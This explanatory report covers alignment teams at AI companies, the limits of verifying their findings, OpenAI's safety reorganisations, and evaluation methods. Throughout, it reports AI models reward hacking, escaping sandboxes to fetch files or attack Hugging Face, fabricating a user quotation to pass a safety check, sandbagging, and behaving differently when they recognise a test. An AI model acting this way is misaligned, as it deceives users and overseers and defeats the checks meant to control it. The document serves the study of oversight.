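# Alignment teams in AI companies and the capacity to verify their work

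## What alignment teams are and why their findings need checking

An alignment team at an AI company studies whether the company's models do what their developers and users intend, and tries to bring the models closer to that goal. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ staff for this work, which mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies use the findings to help decide whether and how to release a model. They publish some of these findings in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its tests and safeguards. Most of the evidence stays inside the company, so customers, governments and everyone else rely on the team's conclusions without being able to see most of what supports them.

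### How companies make and use a frontier model

A model begins as a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the company has the network predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and code, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Anthropic pretrained Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on public internet data, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, according to its *System Card* (2026).

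A pretrained network continues text well but doesn't follow instructions reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Staff give it examples of the answers they want and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of an alignment team's work starts here, because a grader rewards whatever it happens to measure. During the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5.1, some computer-use exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and related cheating appeared in exercises outside the training set. Anthropic's staff audited every exercise of that type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

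During training, the company saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints. It also keeps variants, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also lists preview builds for partners, versions tuned for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Even if a reassuring test of the flagship model is accurate, another version within the company may be riskier.

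Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, often starts before any public release. Anthropic's engineers used its newest models for large software migrations during prerelease testing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company can also release the same weights in more than one form. For example, Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model with looser filters, for vetted organisations.

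Those filters belong to a different branch of safety work from alignment. They are meant to stop people from using the model to build a weapon or break into a power grid. Alignment concerns behaviour that goes against what the developers and users wanted, such as a model lying about whether it has finished a task or reading files outside its assigned area. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks of frontier AI into intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Alignment teams work mostly on unintended behaviour, while safety staff in the wide sense also cover misuse, security, safeguards and preparation for severe risks.

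The distinction is less clear in practice. When one of Fable 5.1's filters blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic found that this arrangement scored slightly worse on alignment than Fable 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

### The company as its own examiner

Alignment staff gather evidence through evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), red-teaming (a search for inputs or situations in which a model or its safeguards fail) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations). Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also holds the training data, logs of internal use and unreleased checkpoints, and it earns money when the models are released.

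Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and they point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend), adds a reason that doesn't depend on such pressure. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that alignment staff close to the product are already rushed and have no product reason to look for misbehaviour too well hidden to annoy customers. This is Apollo's impression, and Apollo has a stake because it plans to carry out such assessments itself. But the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, also lists independence and extra expertise among the benefits of third-party assessment.

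Well-meaning insiders also miss problems. An outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to fetch files it should not have had. The partner searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing unnoticed. Both the partner and Anthropic considered the case minor, but Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators had caught this and a more serious set of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and that its own evaluations had not.

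The company's account is still useful. Its staff know the training run far better than an outsider could, as Apollo Research concedes, and they sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It also gave another of its models, Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to compare them with the draft assessment. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted that it left out two related observations by outside partners. Anthropic replied that it could not describe them without a third party's approval and thought them less concerning than the sandbox case. Anthropic may be right, but readers have only its statements and those of its model to rely on.

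### What verification takes

Brundage and colleagues define verifying as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Verification capacity means having the skilled people, access, methods, independence, and power to report or act that this requires. A gap in any one of these can undermine the result in a different way.

A company can publish a detailed argument, but without skilled people to check it, nobody will find its flaws. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all, on one published safety case about one model. Few organisations can do this kind of work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*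 (2026) attributes the ability to run rigorous external evaluations to "a handful of well-resourced organisations".

Without access, skilled people can examine only what the company chose to show. If they can only query the finished model, with little time and background information, they can give no more than what *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades as basic assurance.

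Evaluators with good access can still reach a wrong answer if their methods are poor. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long a human would need to do them. It first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, meaning that the model had earned credit through a shortcut, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI describes the case in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide that deliberately leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment. Methods are even less developed for scheming, and Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how to test for it correctly, even with perfect access.

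Evaluators are not independent if they need the company's goodwill. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Evaluators can also need goodwill for reasons other than money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It disclosed that METR's need for good working relationships had shaped the process, and that METR had sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

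Outside evaluation also depends on the power to report. In the same exercise, the four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left partway through without the public learning of it. A pilot in which Apollo staff work inside OpenAI goes further, because its terms include a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Even with the power to report, outside evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in actual decisions (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

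### Checking a claim of "no sign of deception"

Anthropic said that its automated monitoring of Fable 5.1's internal use had found no "long-horizon strategic deception".

The wording matters. The same monitoring caught the model inventing a quotation from the user to satisfy a safety check that required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. In another case, the model started a second agent and addressed it as though it were the human user. Most people would call both deceptive. Anthropic classed them as working around restrictions to finish the user's task, reported that such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and reserved the stronger term for sustained scheming. That distinction is defensible, and Anthropic published the examples, but a company that published only the headline would have left readers with a much more favorable picture.

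To confirm the claim, an outsider would need:

- the definition of deception the testers used, and how they classed borderline cases;
- the exact versions they tested, with the tools and safeguards around them, and proof that these match the versions in use;
- the test designs, the number of attempts and the raw transcripts, including the model's written reasoning;
- the share of internal use that the monitors cover, and how often they miss deception that someone has planted on purpose;
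- evidence on whether the model recognised the tests, and whether that changed its behaviour;
- earlier checkpoints, samples of the training data, and a record of what staff changed when they saw bad behaviour;
- the results that the company left out.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) groups much of this evidence under four claims that a developer should be able to support about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that it never occurred in internal deployment, and that someone would have noticed if the model had reasoned about it. The first three depend on the last, since a monitor that cannot detect deception will always report none. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most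 capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes clean results especially hard to interpret, since good behavior prompted by spotting a test is little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness of an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples.

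Anthropic reported that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it used readings of the model's internals to link the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the user cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the good audit results.

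A test's result can depend as much on its conditions as on the model. Google DeepMind researchers planted opportunities for misbehaviour in coding tasks set in Google's own alignment research code (Krakovna, Lindner, Ho et al., 2026, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*). The company's Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, and they rarely seemed to suspect a test. When the prompts encouraged them to act as agents or gave them a hidden goal, they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage. Summarising the study as "no sign of scheming" would be misleading because that describes only the first result.

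Apollo Research describes how a company could remove evidence of a problem without meaning to. Staff notice alarming reasoning partway through training and add examples of better-looking reasoning. Each correction is sensible, but after enough of them the company has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that looks fine, and the final checkpoint will pass whether or not the underlying tendency is gone. Apollo is very uncertain how likely this is. Testing the finished model cannot rule it out, so there is reason to examine earlier checkpoints and the record of corrections.

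Even a long technical publication can leave basic facts unclear. In its safety case, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett and colleagues praised the case's unusually explicit structure but could not determine whether it covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and filters around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

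### Is it true, did they follow the rules, was it reasonable?

That example concerns whether a finding is true. Whether the company followed its own rules is a separate question that needs different evidence. These rules usually appear in a safety framework, a published policy that ties stated risk levels to required safeguards. A checker would want to know whether the required tests took place before the decision, who saw the results, and whether the promised safeguards were running. Brundage and colleagues likewise separate verifying a company's claims from evaluating its conduct against its own policies, regulations and industry practice. A company might run every required test on time and still get a false result because the model recognised the tests, or it might skip a required review of a model that happens to be safe. Barrett and colleagues read the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro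 alongside DeepMind's framework and model card, and could not tell whether the case had informed the deployment decision or was only a research exercise.

It is harder to judge whether the decision was reasonable, because a decision can follow the rules and rest on accurate findings and still be unreasonable. DeepMind argued, roughly, that a scheming model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both, so DeepMind concluded that it cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Even if the tests are right, that conclusion depends on the premise that severe harm requires so much stealth.

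Barrett and colleagues challenged that premise with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Each accident took only one bad change that ordinary controls let through, and no stealth. The examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss was below their own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, and accidents do not show how often a model with bad aims would get a similar opportunity. They do show that the premise needed more support than DeepMind's short analogy with human employees.

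The reviewers had to choose a threshold because the safety case did not define severe harm. DeepMind had said in earlier work that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that, until society agrees, the company has to state what scale of harm its argument covers.

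## Where safety staff sit in AI companies, and how many there are

An alignment team's place in the company affects a good deal of what it can find out and whether anyone acts on its findings. Managers above the team set its priorities, can move its staff to other work, and decide how much compute it gets, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run models. Many alignment experiments involve retraining a model or running it thousands of times, so a team with plenty of staff but few chips may be unable to run some of the experiments it designs.

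### Ways of organising the work

If a company puts its alignment researchers in one central team, the team's leader chooses the questions and can include problems that no current product needs solved, such as how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors. Executives still control the budget and can break up the team. A central team can also lose touch with the models that are about to ship. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes the risk that nobody acts on such a team's warnings as they accumulate, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models.

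The alternative is to spread safety staff through the groups that build models and products. A safety researcher who works beside the training engineers can get a faulty exercise removed the day someone finds it. But the head of the group directs that researcher, and can move the researcher and the chips to a launch that is running late. Staff arranged like this also tend to miss problems that span groups, and distant problems that don't affect any group's current model.

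A company can also set up separate groups for different kinds of risk. OpenAI did this in late 2023, when it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division. According to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems took on the safe deployment of models, Superalignment the alignment of AI more intelligent than humans, and Preparedness safety assessments. Each group has its own head, and whoever manages those heads settles disputes over staff and compute. This makes a group responsible for each listed risk, but an incident may not fit any of those risks.

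For example, in 2026 some OpenAI agents meant to be solving a coding benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported that this went on for months before anyone caught it. The agents knowingly exceeded their task, which is an alignment failure. They also needed hacking skill, which a preparedness group would measure, and a hole in the test environment, which security staff would handle. Each of the three groups could reasonably have assumed that such a case belonged to one of the others. There is no public evidence that this happened at OpenAI, but dividing the work this way makes it possible.

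OpenAI is the best case to study because it has used all of these arrangements since 2023, some of them more than once, and because reporters have covered its reorganisations in more detail than any other company's.

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. The team was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and OpenAI pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

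OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, and all of them said it never received anything close to that.

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's compute as it bought more chips. If its compute grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth.

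Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. On the most lenient reading of its commitment, OpenAI could have said this was on schedule. OpenAI closed the team in 2024, but nobody outside the company could have proved a breach until the four years ended in 2027.

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. Kahn's sources said that leadership routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests, even though the team was far below its 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling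 for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the shortages began. Five backed Leike's account and said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its allocation. Another source said the team had faced shortages from the start. If so, even Sutskever, a cofounder with a board seat, could not get the team what the company had publicly promised.

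The team did publish some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. A source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members, which Goldman (2024) described as folding the team into broader research efforts. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike that they wanted much more testing of models under development and less theorising about how to make future ones safe. That position is respectable and many researchers hold it, but it doesn't explain why the company refused the team compute while the pledge still stood.

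### AGI Readiness, Preparedness and Mission Alignment

By August 2024, OpenAI had lost nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person at most tasks), according to a former researcher cited in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness and later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, followed in October. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and divided its staff among other departments. The AI newsletter Obsolete reported that Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, and that he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

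Much later, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the OpenAI board's safety and security committee, gave the company's account of what became of the work. He said other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do, which leaves it unclear which parts stopped. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports his remarks, which he made during the court battle between Elon Musk and Altman.

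Preparedness, the team for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, has changed the most. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning, without announcing it publicly. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, but by April 2025 he had left the role and chosen to work as an intern on healthcare applications. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The company had moved all safety governance to a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose chair changes every year. Sandhini Agarwal was chair at the time. OpenAI's published framework described the committee but did not name its members.

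Eight months later OpenAI was again looking for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. By the end of July, less than a year and a half after first spreading the work out, it had done so again, dividing the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams.

Two anonymous former OpenAI employees described the earlier changes to Obsolete. One, who had been senior, said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". The other said that information about safety procedures was so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it. Both may have grievances. But if the second is right, even an outsider with free access to OpenAI's staff would have struggled to check whether the company had kept a commitment.

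OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which closed in early 2026, had seven employees. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says that OpenAI created it to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted on Ftrain, likewise described a team meant to communicate the mission to the public and to employees. If these descriptions are right, closing the team ended little or no research into how models behave. Its name makes it easy to mistake for a research team. Gizmodo described it as apparently the successor to Superalignment, and its closure often appears in lists of lost alignment teams.

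Altman had announced the team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team's closure as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company and said the members would do similar work elsewhere. Achiam became chief futurist, then resigned in July 2026 after nearly nine years at OpenAI. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he told staff no single incident had led to his decision, and planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

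### OpenAI's structure since July 2026

Earlier in 2026, Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he told staff this would free up time for raising capital, supply chains and building data centres.

In July, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Chen explained the change in a memo seen by Wired, writing that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim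 basis, reporting to Glaese.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* points out that Glaese reports to Chen. If a safety team wants to delay a model and the researchers want to keep to the schedule, the executive who settles the dispute is also responsible for the schedule. Chen's explanation makes this worry more pressing, because such disputes will come up more often as release cycles get shorter. Still, a safety lead who takes part in research planning can object to a training run before it starts, which is cheaper and probably more effective than objecting to a finished model.

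In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied it, and told The Next Web that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, by then described as head of safety. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the separate risks. Scandinaro stayed at the company and moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

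The Next Web complained that no single team had a complete view of the risks any more. That is less convincing if one executive oversees all the risk areas, but it is still a fair description of the level below Jain, where staff do the assessments. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI slowed its next model in early August because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company calls critical. So somebody could still hold a model back, though OpenAI did not say who made the decision.

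Turnover also makes past safety decisions harder to check. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, among recent departures. One of its sources called the wider run of executive exits a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, which may be true of some of them. But the people who ran safety systems and chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025 no longer work at OpenAI, so anyone who wants to know why the company accepted a particular test result that year has to rely on written records.

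### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic has teams for particular methods as well as for particular risks. According to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations*, it has an interpretability team, and Evan Hubinger leads its alignment stress-testing, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own alignment methods. Hubinger wrote in 2026 that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

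Anthropic also has a safeguards research team, which Mrinank Sharma led from its launch until he resigned in early 2026. Sharma worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, the kind of misuse problem one would expect from the team's name. He also worked on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on a study of 1.5 million conversations to find cases where talking to Claude had distorted someone's view of reality. Both concern how the model itself behaves, so a count of Anthropic's alignment staff based on team names would miss this work.

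Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes Sharma's resignation letter as saying that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". One letter is weak evidence about a whole company, but it suggests that the pressures Leike described also exist outside OpenAI.

Besides the researchers who planted opportunities for misbehaviour in Google's own alignment code, Google DeepMind has interpretability staff, who look for places where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state. Axios reported that the company released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far in December 2025. Open tools let outside researchers do some of this work, at least on models whose weights they can obtain, but their contribution would not be included in a headcount.

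xAI's safety team reportedly has two or three people. A team that small could hardly be divided into separate groups. The same people would have to cover alignment, misuse and preparedness, and nobody would be free to check their work.

### Counting safety staff

The best-known estimate comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's figures: about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. The count leaves out Meta and every Chinese developer. Mentat mainly objects that the count does not define a safety role, although alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

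OpenAI's figure is better documented. Kolter said that about 200 people there work on safety. That is about 4.4% of the company's workforce, which Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI*, put at roughly 4,500 in March 2026. If Olson used a similar number for OpenAI, it accounts for more than half of the 373, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

Kolter's 200 is already a broad count that includes the people who build guardrails and run evaluations, the preparedness and alignment teams, the staff who write the model spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and teams that carry out investigations. He did not give a separate number for alignment.

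The share of a company's staff who work on safety can be several times larger or smaller depending on who is counted. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 200 do alignment research. Counting only them gives a share of about 1%. If OpenAI has another 200 people in information security, content moderation and public policy, counting them along with the original 200 gives about 9%. Both percentages would be accurate, and a company could publish whichever suited it. At OpenAI's size, every 100 additional people counted raise the share by about 2.2 percentage points.

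Comparisons over time have the same weakness. OpenAI had 770 employees when The Information counted them, apparently in late 2023, and its Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed a few months later. That team worked only on the alignment of future systems, yet it made up about 3% of the company, not far below the share of all OpenAI's safety groups combined in 2026. Since OpenAI had other safety teams in 2024, the overall share has probably fallen since then. It may fall further, because Mentat notes that OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its headcount during 2026. If it did so without hiring for safety, 200 safety staff would be little more than 2% of the company.

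Some researchers have looked at output instead. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* estimates what share of the companies' research is about safety, but warns at the outset that this number is only dubiously linked to what one wants to know. One reason is that companies decide what to publish. Brundage left OpenAI partly because of its decisions about what to publish.

None of these numbers measures influence. Superalignment had perhaps 3% of OpenAI's staff and was publicly promised 20% of its compute, but seems to have received only 1% or 2% of that compute. It would be more useful to know how much compute each safety team asked for and how much it got, who can reassign its people, and whether its leader can take a disagreement to someone who doesn't also run research. A headcount would also have missed Superalignment's most damaging loss, because Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI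 in November 2023 but formally remained an employee until May 2024.

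## How evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability produce evidence about a model

How much an alignment team can establish also depends on its methods. Anthropic used most of the common ones on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it opened to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's online summary of part of the system card, reports that the company called it both the best-aligned model it had released and the one that probably carried the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because a more capable model may misbehave less often and still do more damage when it does. Testers therefore have to measure what a model can do as well as what it tends to do.

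### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, such as find a security hole in a program. Testers need a set of tasks, a way to score them, and a version of the model that will really try, often the helpful-only variant. The tools and number of attempts they give the model can change the result a great deal. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

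CyberGym, a public benchmark, contains 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. For each flaw, the model receives the code and a short description, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs the input on the versions of the software from before and after the fix, so no human has to judge the result. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 67%. With that many tasks, luck alone would move a score by only about two percentage points either way.

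Anyone with access to the model could repeat this test if Anthropic also told them which tools and settings it used. But public tasks can end up in training data, and a high score may then partly reflect memorization. Companies therefore keep some tests private, but then outsiders cannot repeat them.

A high score is good evidence of an ability if the model did not cheat. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because better tools or instructions might have raised the score, or the model may have been sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen et al., 2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, examined whether sandbagging can be detected. One group prepared five models, some of which would deliberately do badly in certain conditions, and another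 group tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. The most promising method was to train each model briefly on a correct demonstration of the task, which restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An outsider would also need permission to train the model.

### Tests of behaviour

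To find out what a model tends to do, testers put it in a situation where misbehaviour is possible or tempting, repeat the test many times, and have a person or another model grade the transcripts. Anthropic automates much of this with Petri, a tool it has released publicly. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. One model plays the user and simulates the output of any tools, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used simulations like these to collect cases of agents altering records and hiding a code change.

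Another laboratory can run the same scenarios on any model it can query. The transcripts will differ because models' answers vary from run to run, but the laboratory can compare how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. It should also have people read a sample of the transcripts, since the grading model makes mistakes.

hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another part of the same summary, reports that the final version of Mythos Preview failed one test of reckless behaviour 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a second test, set in the coding tool Claude Code, the rates were much higher. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. The testers used prefills in this second test, meaning they wrote the opening of the model's turn and let it continue from there. Each rate applies only to the conditions of its test,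 not to the model's behaviour in general, and the improvement over older models under the same conditions is easier to trust than the rates themselves.

Companies also monitor real use. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitors flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs), clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%, and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Monitoring covers real conditions that tests can only imitate, but nobody without access to Anthropic's logs can recalculate these figures.

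### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

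| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 3 |

The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. It doesn't mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be lower. To support a bound as low as 0.0002%, a company would need about 1.5 million trials without a failure.

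All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they often don't. Anthropic later built a faulty hacking exercise that a model could solve only by attacking systems it wasn't permitted to attack. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. If this model had passed all 1,000 ordinary tasks in a test, and 1% of its real tasks were broken in the same way as the exercise, it would fail in about 0.8% of all uses, or 8,000 times in a million. The calculation from the test would have given an upper bound of 3,000. That bound applies only to tasks like those in the test.

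Trials also provide less evidence when they are nearly identical. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that one of its test suites consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). A thousand such variants provide much less information than a thousand separate situations. In the worst case, every variant of a scenario gives the same answer, so the suite amounts to only three trials. Finding no failures in three trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence.

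Graders miss failures too. If a grader misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials doubles to 0.6%. The bound also doesn't hold if staff correct the model between runs of the same test, as in Apollo Research's example.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness invalidates the bound, and running more trials does not help, because the model may treat the whole test as a special case. Anthropic withheld the full results of the three-scenario suite because Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to match what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models had.

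In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni et al., 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a set of rules against scheming before acting. They looked for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

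However, the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably in an alignment test. Training might have made them more honest, or it might have made them better at spotting when their honesty was being tested. To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning so that some copies concluded the situation was a test and others concluded it was real, then let the models continue. They could not simply compare aware runs with unaware ones, because those runs may differ in other ways. The models took covert actions less often when the edited reasoning concluded that the situation was a test, and more often when it concluded that the situation was real. Awareness therefore probably accounts for some of the roughly thirty-fold improvement in o3, but the researchers could not say how much.

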